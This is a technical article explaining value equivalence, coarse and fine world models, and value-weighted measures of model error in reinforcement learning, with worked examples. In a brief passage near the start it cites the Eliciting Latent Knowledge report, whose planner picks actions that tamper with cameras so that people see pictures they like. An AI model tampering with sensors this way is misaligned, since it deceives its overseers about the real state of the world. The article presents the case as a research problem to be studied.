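# Value equivalence and decision-weighted measures of mismatch between world models

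## World models, values and coarser descriptions

A world model describes the states some part of the world can be in and how actions change it. An agent, whether a person or a machine, uses one to predict events and plan actions. Two world models of the same thing often differ in detail. A householder may sort tap water into clear and cloudy, while a machine with a chemical sensor also distinguishes safe water from toxic. How much does that difference matter for what the householder cares about?

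Almost any two models differ in many of their predictions, and most of those differences are of no interest, so it would not help much to count the predictions that the householder's model cannot make. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a dissertation on how learning agents can use simplified descriptions, gives the example of an agent that must walk down a wide hallway to the exit at the far end. A full description records the agent's position along the hall and its position across it. Leaving out the position across reduces a grid of N × M squares to M rows without changing the best way out. Leaving out the difference between safe and toxic water presumably would change the best action. Decision-weighted measures of mismatch try to distinguish the two cases by comparing what models lead an agent to value and do, ignoring differences in prediction that change neither.

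The question is more acute in AI safety, because a machine's model may contain more detail than any person can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts from a system trained to predict what cameras will show. A planner searches for actions that lead to pictures people like, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

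Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect machines and people each to have concepts the other lacks. This is more a premise than a finding, though they give examples. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised expert Go players, and they say the general idea behind it has still not been explained. In chess, researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, so a coarse model can be refined.

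### States, actions and values

People use the phrase "world model" loosely. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count at least six kinds of object that go by the name, among them video predictors and engines for synthetic training data. On their broad reading, any model that predicts or generates future states qualifies. On their narrow reading, the model must also support questions about what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way. Planning needs the narrow kind. In its simplest form it has three parts:

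M = (S, A, p)

S is the set of states the world can be in, according to the model. A is the set of actions available to the agent. The transition rule p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones (the Markov property).

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. It is a complete plan of behaviour, with an answer for every state that might come up. A reward r(s, a) is a number for how good the immediate result of an action is, averaged over the states it may lead to. The discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, sets how much later rewards count: a reward t steps ahead enters the total with weight γᵗ. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the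 standard value function, which is the expected discounted total from a given state onward:

v_π(s) = E_π( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the first state is s )

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E_π averages over the possible sequences of events when the agent follows π. Grimm and colleagues include the reward in the model, so "model" in their paper means the pair (r, p). Keeping the reward separate is useful when the models belong to different parties, because a person and a machine may agree on how the world changes but disagree on what is good.

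The Bellman operator reaches the same values one step at a time. It turns any guess v about how good each state is into a new guess:

(T_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · ( r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) )

A Bellman update adds the immediate reward to the discounted guess for the next state's value, and averages over actions and outcomes. Repeated updates converge to v_π from any starting guess. If a policy earns 0.8 at every step in every state and γ = 0.5, its value is 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + … = 1.6. From a guess of 0 everywhere, successive updates give 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, each halving the remaining gap.

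It is an assumption that a sum of rewards can express everything an agent might want. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* adopts it under its usual name, the reward hypothesis, and adds that it deserves a fuller philosophical treatment. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, do without it. They attach worth to whole trajectories, the sequences of states and actions from beginning to end. A person's "ontology", in their terms, is a function λ that gives, for each trajectory ξ, the strength of every feature ω that the person cares about. With R(ω) for how much the person likes a feature, the worth of a trajectory is

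G(ξ) = Σ_ω λ(ξ)(ω) · R(ω)

Discounted rewards are the special case in which the features are single transitions. Two trajectories with the same feature strengths have the same worth, however much they differ otherwise, so on this account a person's values already imply a coarser description of trajectories.

### Coarse and fine models

Of two models, call the one with fewer distinctions coarse and the one with more distinctions fine. If the fine model also draws every distinction of the coarse one, each fine state belongs to exactly one coarse state, and a function records which:

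φ: S → S̄

The coarsening map is a function from the set of fine states S to the set of coarse states S̄. The reinforcement-learning literature calls it a "state abstraction", and the fine model is a refinement of the coarse one. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman, 2006) defines refinement for any two groupings of the same states. A grouping φ₁ is finer than φ₂ if φ₂ merges all the states that φ₁ merges, meaning that φ₁(s) = φ₁(t) always implies φ₂(s) = φ₂(t).

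A lost distinction is a difference between two fine states s and t that φ merges, so that s ≠ t but φ(s) = φ(t). Losing the distinction between two adjacent squares in the hallway, for example, is harmless.

Losing a distinction differs from being unable to observe it. In Lang and Forré's framework, people can care about a feature they cannot detect, such as the correctness of a long proof. Likewise, someone who worries that the tap water is toxic but cannot test it has a model that includes toxic states, and lacks only evidence. The householder's coarse model has no toxic states, so it cannot represent uncertainty about whether the water is toxic.

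In many pairs of models, neither model refines the other. For example, one model might sort water into clear and cloudy, while another sorts it into safe and toxic. Each draws a distinction that the other lacks, so there is no coarsening map in either direction, and the models are called cross-cutting. Hewitt and colleagues expect gaps of this kind, with concepts missing on both sides.

Even where a coarsening map exists, it fixes only which states go together and leaves open how the coarse states behave. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which φ merges two states, 2a and 2b, that lead to states 3 and 4 respectively. From the merged state, what comes next depends on how the agent got there, and the Markov property fails. The usual repair is to choose weights w(s) that add up to 1 within each coarse state, and to average:

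p̄(s̄′ | s̄, a) = Σ_{s in s̄} w(s) · Σ_{s′ in s̄′} p(s′ | s, a)

The weights can be chosen freely, so the same φ is compatible with many coarse models. Suppose toxic water corroded the pipes, so that clear toxic water always turned cloudy the next day while clear safe water stayed clear. A weight of 0.25 on the toxic state gives clear water a 0.75 chance of staying clear, and a weight of 0.5 gives it a 0.5 chance. Which figure is more accurate depends on how often clear water is toxic, which the coarse model cannot represent.

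Values enter through a utility function, which gives every state a number:

U: S → ℝ

For a planner, the reward of an action is the expected utility of the state it leads to, r(s, a) = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · U(s′). De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, points out that such utilities are defined only on the states of one particular model. For example, an agent might have a goal about temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects. Until someone translates the old utility, the agent has no way to rank the new states.

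Regret puts a figure on a bad choice. It needs a stated standard, meaning a world model together with a utility. By that standard, the regret of a policy is the value an agent loses by following it instead of the best available policy:

regret(π) = max_π′ E( v_π′(s₀) ) − E( v_π(s₀) )

E averages over the starting state s₀. (Learning theorists also use "regret" for the total reward that an agent forgoes while it is still learning.) *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* defines a closely related quantity, the value loss of a coarsening, as the smallest regret, measured in the fine model, of any policy that treats merged states alike. Acting on a given coarse model can lead to more regret than this, because the policy that is best in the coarse model may not be the coarse policy that does best in the world.

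### The water supply

Let the fine model have four states: clear-safe, clear-toxic, cloudy-safe and cloudy-toxic. The coarse model has two states, clear with utility 1 and cloudy with utility 0. The coarsening map sends clear-safe and clear-toxic to clear, and cloudy-safe and cloudy-toxic to cloudy.

The householder chooses once between two treatments. A filter gives clear water with probability 0.8, and the water is always safe. An additive gives clear water with probability 0.9, and the water is always toxic. The state of the supply beforehand makes no difference.

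| Resulting water | Filter | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-safe | 0.8 | 0 |
| Clear-toxic | 0 | 0.9 |
| Cloudy-safe | 0.2 | 0 |
| Cloudy-toxic | 0 | 0.1 |
| Clear (coarse model) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Cloudy (coarse model) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Because the starting state has no influence, the weights cause no problem. The coarse probabilities are plain sums of the fine ones, and the coarse model's forecasts of clarity are exactly right.

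There is only one decision and nothing follows it, so the discount factor has no effect and each treatment's value is its expected utility. The filter's value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the additive's is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Under the coarse model, the additive is therefore the better choice, with a regret of 0 compared with 0.1 for the filter. This calculation leaves out any regret over toxicity.

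### Prediction, evaluation and choice

Two world models can match in three distinct senses: they make the same predictions, a policy has the same value in both, or the same action is best in both.

When one model is a coarsening of the other, the kinds of exact agreement between them can be ranked from strongest to weakest. Walsh and colleagues describe coarsenings that preserve the one-step model, which means that merged states have the same rewards and the same chances of leading to each coarse state. Weaker coarsenings preserve the values of actions under every policy, and still weaker ones preserve them only under the best policy. The next kind preserves only the best action and its value, and the weakest preserves only the best action. Each condition implies all the weaker ones, but the reverse implications do not hold in general.

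Walsh and colleagues illustrate the gaps with a small grid world whose states have a colour, a counter and two coordinates. Preserving the values of all actions under the best policy takes the colour and both coordinates. Both coordinates are enough to preserve the best action and its value, and one coordinate is enough to preserve the best action alone. But if the agent plans afresh in the one-coordinate model, it arrives at a policy that is not the best one in the full grid. A coarser description can therefore be detailed enough to specify the best action in every state and still be a poor substitute for the full model in planning.

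Learned models rarely agree exactly on anything, so the order holds only loosely for them. Yu and colleagues arrange the tests that researchers now use into levels, from matching recorded futures, through getting the effects of actions right, predicting reward and value, and ranking policies, to improving decisions. They warn that a model can do modestly at a low level and well at a high one, or the reverse. One benchmark in their survey, WorldArena, scores models on both video quality and usefulness for robot control, and the two rankings differ. Value equivalence, the agreement of two models on Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions, tests evaluation and leaves much of what the models predict unconstrained.

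In the water example, the two models agree in every prediction about clarity, and the coarse one makes no prediction about safety. The example does not yet determine whether they also agree in evaluation and choice, because it assigns utilities only to clear and cloudy, not to the four fine states.

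## Value equivalence: models that give the same evaluations

A planner that works with values never uses a transition probability on its own. The probabilities enter only through Bellman updates. Grimm and colleagues therefore compare models by their updates. Take two models, m = (r, p) and m̃ = (r̃, p̃), with the same states and actions. Choose a set Π of policies and a set V of functions that give every state a number. The models are value equivalent with respect to Π and V if

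T_π v = T̃_π v for every policy π in Π and every function v in V

where T_π and T̃_π are their Bellman operators.

Two models can be equivalent for one choice of Π and V but not for another, so calling them value equivalent means little without naming the sets. The functions in V can be any numbers a planner might assign to the states, including its rough intermediate estimates, and need not be the true values of any policy. Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity for a model should devote it to the policies and functions it will actually use.

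### A model that is wrong about every outcome

Suppose that in state s an agent has a single action, which earns nothing and leads to one of three states: low, middle or high. Let v give these states 0, 1 and 2. In the world, the agent arrives in low or high with equal chance. The model predicts middle for certain, and is right about everything that happens elsewhere. With γ = 0.5, the updates at s are:

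- World: 0 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.5
- Model: 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The updates agree even though the model gives probability 0 to both outcomes that occur. Anyone who scored the model by its forecasts would reject it after one observation.

The models are no longer equivalent if we add v² as a second function, which gives the three states the values 0, 1 and 4. Its average over next states is 2 in the world and 1 in the model, so the updates are 1 and 0.5. Together, the two functions determine the true probabilities. If the three probabilities add up to 1, the average of v is 1 and the average of v² is 2, then low and high must each have probability 0.5.

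Whether the model is good enough therefore depends on what the states are worth. If high is worth twice as much as middle, the model gives s the correct value despite its mistake. If high is worth four times as much as middle, the model gives s half its correct value.

### Why more policies and functions leave fewer models

Each pair of a policy in Π and a function in V adds one equation per state that an equivalent model must satisfy, so enlarging Π or V either shrinks the class of equivalent models or leaves it unchanged. The true model satisfies every equation. If an agent can represent only a limited family of models that excludes the true one, there may be no model in that family that satisfies them all.

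Adding a policy or function to the sets on which models must agree does not always rule out more models. In any state, the update for a policy is a weighted average of the updates for single actions. Two models that agree on "always use the filter" and "always use the additive" therefore agree on every policy for treating water, including those that mix the treatments or choose by the state of the supply. One policy per action is enough to cover all the others. Similarly, Grimm and colleagues prove that agreement on the functions in V extends to their span, the set of all their linear combinations. With |S| states, any |S| linearly independent functions span the set of all functions of the state.

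The rule for functions requires that the two models share a reward or that the weights in the combination add up to 1, a condition that their statement of the rule omits. Without it, an error in the reward can cancel an error in the transitions for one function but not for its multiples. For example, a second model of state s might predict high with certainty and a reward of −0.5. Its update for v is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, which is correct. Its update for 2v is −0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 1.5, but the correct update is 1. Adding the function that is 0 everywhere to V prevents this, because that function's update is the reward alone, so the models must agree on the reward.

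If a function is 1 in a single state s′ and 0 in all others, its average over next states is the probability of reaching s′. Two models with the same reward that agree on all |S| such functions, under one policy per action, therefore agree on every transition probability, which is why the class collapses to the true model. These functions span all the others, so agreement on any |S| linearly independent functions has the same effect.

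Grimm and colleagues also work out how fast the class shrinks when the reward is common knowledge. A transition rule is a table with |S||A| rows, one for each state and action. Each row holds |S| probabilities that add up to 1, so the table has |S||A|(|S| − 1) free numbers. For the water supply, with four states and two treatments, that makes 24. After agreement on m linearly independent policies and k linearly independent functions, the number still free is at most

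|S|( |S||A| − mk )

The bound depends on the number of policies multiplied by the number of functions, because each new function tests the model separately under each policy. With both treatments in Π, the bound for the water supply is 24 after one function, 16 after two, 8 after three and 0 after four. If Π contains only the policy of always filtering, the bound never reaches 0, however many functions are added, because none of them tests the model's predictions about the additive. The proof needs the policies to be independent in every state, since a second policy that differs from the first in just one state adds information only there. The bound is also slightly loose, because it ignores that each row of probabilities adds up to 1. A constant function therefore has the same expected value under every model, so |S| − 1 other functions can be enough. This is why v and v² were enough to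 determine the probabilities of three outcomes.

### Stopping short of the collapse

A class with one member is of little use to an agent that cannot represent the true model, so the practical interest lies in small sets. Grimm and colleagues give an example with three states in the supplement to their paper. Every move into state 1 earns 1. From states 2 and 3, every action leads back to state 1. From state 1 the agent has two actions:

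| Action in state 1 | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

States 2 and 3 have the same value under every policy, since both earn 1 and lead straight to state 1. A model that moved the 0.4 in the first row from state 2 to state 3 would still give every policy its correct value. The error also wouldn't affect a planner whose first guess gives states 2 and 3 the same value, because every later update keeps those two values equal.

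This last property is essential because agreement on V generally guarantees only that the models give the same result for one update. That result may be a function outside V on which the models differ, so the next step of planning can be wrong.

The example also shows how an agent can gain by fitting values instead of observed frequencies. Suppose it can represent only models in which a move from state 1 is equally likely to end in state 1 or state 3. The closest fit to observed frequencies gives action a the probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and leaves b unchanged. The agent then wrongly prefers b, because b seems more likely to return to state 1. If the agent instead fits the function that is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, it gives a the probabilities 0.5, 0 and 0.5. This model describes where a leads less accurately, but the agent now chooses a.

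Agents that group states together are a special case. Grimm and colleagues note that if an agent gives every state in a group the same value, it cannot tell apart two models with the same transition probabilities between groups. For example, a householder who values only clarity cannot distinguish the true model of the water supply from a four-state model that is right about clarity but has the additive always producing safe water. The two models are value equivalent with respect to every function of clarity, but a single function that gives clear-toxic a lower value than clear-safe is enough to distinguish them.

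### Recovering a world model from values or behaviour

The collapse result assumes that someone chooses the policies and functions. An agent trained for many purposes may already have enough of them, and two lines of work concern when its values or its behaviour determine a model of the world.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from an agent's Q-values. Q_g(s, a) is the expected discounted total under reward function g when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. In their setting the reward depends on the state reached, so

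Q_g(s, a) = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · ( r_g(s′) + γ v_g(s′) )

If the Q-values, policies and rewards are known, p is the only unknown in this equation. For a given state and action, each reward function gives one linear equation in the next-state probabilities.

How many equations are enough depends on whether chance is involved. Suppose the bracket comes to 0, 1 and 2 for the low, middle and high states, and the Q-value is 1. The next state must be middle if the world is deterministic, but with chance it could also be low or high with equal probability. Letcher and colleagues prove that almost any single reward function is enough in a finite deterministic world. The exceptions involve ties between states. For example, in a maze that rewards only reaching the exit, two squares at the same distance from it have the same value, so one cannot tell from the Q-values which of them a move leads to. In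 a finite world with chance, almost any choice of |S| reward functions is enough. If each action can lead to at most N states and one knows which, N − 1 reward functions are enough.

Adding policies does not make up for having too few reward functions. For any number of states from four up, Letcher and colleagues construct worlds whose transition probabilities cannot be recovered from a single reward function, even with the Q-values of all policies at all discount factors.

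In practice, a few goals can be enough to recover an accurate transition model, even when the theorems don't guarantee it. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four fingertip positions, far fewer goals than their guarantee for continuous worlds requires. Although the Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, the transition model recovered from them had an error of 0.00012. Plans made with this model were near-optimal for reaching a target velocity, even though training had included no velocity goals.

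In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use only an agent's behaviour. The agent receives goals built from sequences of sub-goals and alternatives joined by "or". Its competence is described by a depth n, the length of the longest sequence of sub-goals it can handle, and a failure rate δ. Its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

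To estimate the probability p that action a in state s leads to s′, one offers the agent a choice. It must try a in s a hundred times, say, and bet either that s′ will follow at most k times or that it will follow more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of the bets. A competent agent takes the likelier one. If p is 0.3, its choice switches when k is near 30, so the switching point gives an estimate p̂. Richens and colleagues prove that a method of this kind satisfies

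|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.5, n = 201 and an agent that never falls short, the error is at most 0.05. For p = 0.01 it is at most about 0.01, which is as large as the probability itself, so even an estimate of zero would be within the guarantee. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a competent agent may not need to learn about rare transitions. They also prove that if an agent is good only at goals about the very next state, its policy puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities, so it does not need a world model.

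Their theorem assumes a deterministic agent that can see the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions but requires a failure rate below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two bets wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent, and its tosses carry no information about p.

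| Work | Starting point | Main assumptions | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm and colleagues | Updates for one policy per action and one independent function per state | Finite world; known reward | All transition probabilities |
| Letcher and colleagues | Q-values, policies and rewards | Finite deterministic world; one reward function without ties | All transitions |
| Letcher and colleagues | Q-values, policies and rewards | Finite world with chance; as many reward functions as states, in general position | All transition probabilities |
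| Richens and colleagues | Choices between composite goals | Finite, unchanging, fully observed world in which every state can be reached from every other; deterministic agent | Probabilities within an error that shrinks with depth |
| Cifuentes | The same | As above, but the agent may randomise and need not see the state; failure rate below one half | The same, with a weaker bound |

All of these results take the set of states as given, and Cifuentes shows how much depends on this. The theorem for hidden states holds only because the goals refer to the real states, even when the agent cannot see them. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. By the same reasoning, an agent could be perfectly competent at every goal about the clarity of water without any information about the water's toxicity.

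### Proper value equivalence

One-step agreement is a strict requirement for an agent that cares only about long-run totals. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relax it by letting errors cancel over several steps. Two models are order-k equivalent if k updates in a row give the same result:

T_π^k v = T̃_π^k v for every π in Π and every v in V

Since repeated updates lead to v_π from any function, V drops out of the definition in the limit of large k. Two models are properly value equivalent with respect to Π if

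v_π = ṽ_π for every policy π in Π

A two-state version of one of their constructions shows how much a value-equivalent model can differ from the world. The world alternates between states A and B, with a reward of 1 for leaving A and 0 for leaving B. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, A is worth 4/3 and B is worth 2/3. In the model, each state leads only back to itself, and the agent earns 2/3 at every step in A or 1/3 at every step in B. A and B are therefore worth 4/3 and 2/3 in the model too.

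The model gets every transition and reward wrong but both values right. Starting from a guess of 0, A's estimated value after one update is 1 in the world and 2/3 in the model. After two updates it is 1 in both, and after three it is 1.25 in the world and about 1.17 in the model. The model is therefore equivalent to the world at order 2 and its multiples, and in the limit, but not at order 1 or 3.

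#### Why the proper class need not collapse

When V contains all functions, one-step equivalence tests every policy on every function, whereas proper equivalence tests each policy only on its own value function. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model is properly equivalent for a policy exactly when its update leaves the policy's true value function unchanged, so that T̃_π v_π = v_π. The value functions of all policies may make up only a small part of the possible functions. In the three-state example, they all give states 2 and 3 the same value, so testing on them cannot detect how the model divides probability between those two states. Letcher and colleagues construct worlds where the same is true for every possible reward function.

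Grimm and colleagues also randomly sampled a properly equivalent model for Four Rooms, a small grid world. It contained many diagonal moves, which the real grid does not allow. The errors balanced out, so every policy kept its correct value.

#### Why planning still works

A model that is properly equivalent for all deterministic policies is sufficient for finding an optimal policy. Let π* be a deterministic policy that is optimal in the world, and let π̃ be one that is optimal in the model. Each has the same value in the world as in the model, so if π̃ were worse than π* from some state in the world, it would also be worse in the model, which contradicts its optimality there. Randomised policies can be left out because a finite world of this kind always has a deterministic optimal policy. Leaving them out sometimes admits more models, since a model may give the correct value for every deterministic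 policy but the wrong value for one that moves randomly between two states.

The guarantee requires Π to include every deterministic policy. If Π omits one that happens to be the only optimal policy, the model may undervalue it and the planner will choose another. Four Rooms, with 68 states and four moves in the 2020 experiments, has about 9 × 10⁴⁰ deterministic policies, so a learning system can check only a tiny sample. Grimm and colleagues show that MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans in board games and Atari games with a learned model, in effect reduces a bound on the error for a single policy, the one it is currently following. The theorem does not cover a model fitted in that way.

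#### Ignoring a superfluous factor

Proper equivalence allows a model to be wrong about things that make no difference to value. Suppose each state has two parts, x and y, and the value of every policy in Π depends only on x. Grimm and colleagues give the background of an image as an example of such a y. They construct a model that keeps the rewards and the behaviour of x but sends y to some fixed y₀ at every step. This leaves the policy values unchanged because they do not depend on y. Each choice of y₀ gives another such model, so the more values y can take, the more models are properly equivalent. One-step equivalence over all functions rules out the models that are wrong about y. For example, the function that is 0 where y = y₀ and 1 elsewhere always has expected value 0 after one step in the model, but not in the environment.

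The condition on Π is stronger than it looks, because a policy can depend on a factor that doesn't affect reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 at each step if it works and 0 if it rests, while a lamp alternates between green and red. In the model, the lamp's next colour is always green. With γ = 0.5, "always work" has a value of 2 in both the world and the model. But "work only when the lamp is green", starting from green, has a value of 4/3 in the world and 2 in the model.

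If Π contained every deterministic policy and y still made no difference to any of their values, the choice of action could not matter in any state. The result about superfluous factors is therefore useful mainly for sets of policies that ignore the factor. A planner loses nothing by considering only such policies when y affects neither the rewards nor the behaviour of x, because one of them is then optimal. In the lamp example, the model still leads the agent to work all the time.

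Which details are irrelevant depends on the reward. In the water supply example, if the reward counts only how clear the water is, then whether the water is safe is as irrelevant as the lamp.

### A change in attitude to risk

Both kinds of equivalence concern averages. In *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) consider an agent that also cares about the spread of outcomes. Their counterexample has one state and two actions. Action a always earns 0. Action b gains or loses 1 with equal chance at each step, but in the model it also always earns 0.

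Every policy has value 0 in both, so the model is properly value equivalent for all policies. But with γ = 0.5, the total from always choosing b is actually spread evenly between −2 and 2, while in the model it is always 0. An agent that judges a policy by its average minus half its variance should give b a score of −2/3 and choose a. One that judges by the average of the worst half of outcomes should give b a score of −1. Both agents see no difference between the actions when they plan in the model, so they may choose b. The model fails for the same reason as the one that replaced a toss-up between 0 and 2 with a certain 1.

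The problem extends beyond this example. Kastner and colleagues prove that a way of scoring outcomes is safe to use in every model that is properly equivalent for all policies only if it is an increasing function of the expected total reward. For a broad family of risk measures, they also construct worlds where the loss from every starting state is at least a fixed share of the largest possible total reward. This share grows with the agent's aversion to risk.

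Kastner and colleagues address this with a stricter condition, proper distribution equivalence, which requires the total to have the same probability distribution in both models for every policy. An agent can then plan with any risk measure. A full distribution has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so they also define a practical version in which the models match only chosen statistics. For example, a model that matches the mean and variance of the total for every policy supports planning by any weighted combination of the two, but not necessarily planning based on the worst tenth of outcomes.

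A model fitted to one standard of value can thus give wrong evaluations under another, even when both standards use the same rewards. Matching the whole distribution of total rewards keeps the evaluations correct when the attitude to risk changes, but only for the reward function that produced those totals. If that function counts only clarity, a model in which the additive makes safe water gives the correct distribution of totals for both treatments, but it would mislead anyone who also cared about toxicity.

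## Weighting prediction errors by their effect on value

Value equivalence is a yes-or-no test, and learned models almost never pass it. A model fails whether its Bellman updates are off by a thousandth or are useless. Comparing imperfect models requires a measure of how wrong each one is.

### Measures that ignore value

Suppose that, for some state and action, the world gives the next state the probabilities p and a model gives it the probabilities p̂. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

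TV(p, p̂) = ½ Σ_s′ | p(s′) − p̂(s′) |

It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest gap between the probabilities that p and p̂ give to any event. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares ratios instead:

KL(p ‖ p̂) = Σ_s′ p(s′) · log( p(s′) / p̂(s′) )

Maximum-likelihood training, the usual way to fit a model, minimizes the model's KL divergence from the observed frequencies. This divergence is infinite if the model gives probability 0 to something that can happen. The model that predicted the middle state with certainty, when the world leads to the low or high state, therefore gets the worst possible score on both measures, although it gave the right value.

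Neither measure applies directly to a coarse model and a fine one, because their states differ. Research on causal abstraction, which studies when a high-level causal model correctly summarises a detailed one, compares two routes to a coarse prediction. "Intervene, then coarsen" takes the action in the fine model and adds up the probabilities within each coarse state. "Coarsen, then intervene" replaces the starting state s with φ(s) and takes the action in the coarse model. The causal-abstraction error is the largest distance between the two results:

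max over s and a of TV( φ[p(· | s, a)], p̄(· | φ(s), a) )

Here φ[p] is the distribution over coarse states that p implies. In the example where toxic water corrodes the pipes and turns cloudy, a coarse model that gives clear water a 0.75 chance of staying clear is off by 0.25 for safe water and by 0.75 for toxic water, so its error is at least 0.75. No coarse model can have an error below 0.5, because it must assign the same probability to both kinds of water.

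The error for the choice between filter and additive is 0 because the coarse model forecasts clarity exactly. The calculation does not depend on what anyone wants from the water.

### The value-weighted error

To bring values in, let V give each next state a number. The value-weighted error is the difference that the model's mistake makes to the expected value of the next state:

|(P − P̂)V|(s, a) = | Σ_s′ ( p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a) ) · V(s′) |

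Suppose three possible next states are worth 0, 0 and 10. Model A moves 0.3 of probability from the first state to the second, and Model B moves 0.05 from the first to the third.

| | World | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state (value 0) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Second state (value 0) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Third state (value 10) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Expected value | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Value-weighted error | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
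| Total variation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| KL divergence (natural log) | 0 | 0.234 | 0.012 |

Maximum likelihood strongly favours Model B, whose KL divergence is about a twentieth of Model A's, but Model A is the better choice for estimating the expected value. Yu and colleagues trace this conflict to objective mismatch, an established problem in model-based reinforcement learning where how well a model predicts the next step is often a poor guide to how well an agent performs with it.

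The value-weighted error is never more than the total variation distance times the range of V. With a range of 10, this limit is 3 for Model A, whose actual error is 0, and 0.5 for Model B, whose actual error is also 0.5. A model with a small total variation distance therefore has a small error for every value function of moderate range, but a model with a large distance may have a small error for some value functions and a large one for others.

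#### Guarding against the worst value function

In 2017, Amir-massoud Farahmand, André Barreto and Daniel Nikovski made the weighted error into a training objective, value-aware model learning. It does not rely on a single V. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the loss penalises the worst discrepancy over a whole class 𝒱 of value functions:

L(P̂) = E( max over V in 𝒱 of |(P − P̂)V|² )

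E averages over the states and actions in the training data, and each state and action gets its own worst function.

The choice of class matters a great deal. If 𝒱 contains only the function with values 0, 0 and 10, Model A has no loss. If 𝒱 contains every function with values between 0 and 10, the worst one for Model A gives 0 to the first state and 10 to the second, which makes the error 0.3 × 10 = 3 before squaring. Model B's error is still 0.5. In general, the worst error over all functions in a given range is the total variation distance times that range, so a class this broad restores the value-free ranking. (Le Cam's deficiency takes a similar worst case, over all bounded decision problems.)

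A common compromise is to allow only functions that change by at most C per unit of distance between states. Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, show that minimising the loss then amounts to minimising the Wasserstein distance. That distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times how far it moves. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the Wasserstein distance gives only an upper bound on the loss for a strictly smaller class of functions.

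The result depends on how we define the distance between states. If it is the difference in their values, Model A is at distance 0 from the world and Model B at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, the same as their value-weighted errors. The two measures differ for the model that predicts middle for certain. Its distance is 1, because half the probability has to move up by 1 and half down by 1, but its value-weighted error is 0, because those errors cancel in the expected value.

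### From one-step errors to long-run values

A small error at each step can add up to a large error in the value of a policy. Suppose the world and the model have the same rewards. Let v_π and v̂_π be the values of policy π in the world and in the model, and let ε be the largest value-weighted error in any state under π, with v_π as the weights. The rewards cancel, so

v_π − v̂_π = γ( P_π v_π − P̂_π v̂_π )

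= γ( P_π − P̂_π )v_π + γP̂_π( v_π − v̂_π )

max |v_π − v̂_π| ≤ γε + γ · max |v_π − v̂_π|

The last line holds because averaging over next states cannot increase the largest gap. Collecting terms gives the bound:

max |v_π − v̂_π| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.5 per step can shift a policy's value by up to 4.5. Model B reaches this limit if the probabilities in the table apply from every state and the agent earns −0.9 at each step in the first or second state and 9.1 in the third. The true values of the states are 0, 0 and 10, but under Model B they are 4.5, 4.5 and 14.5. All three values are wrong by 4.5, but the differences between them are right, so an error in value need not lead to a bad choice.

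*Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) extends the bound to updates over several steps. A model is approximately value equivalent if k successive updates give results within ε of the correct ones, for every policy and function in the chosen sets. If those functions include the policies' own value functions, the value of each of those policies is off by at most ε / (1 − γᵏ). When k = 1 and the rewards are known, ε is γ times the value-weighted error, which gives the bound above.

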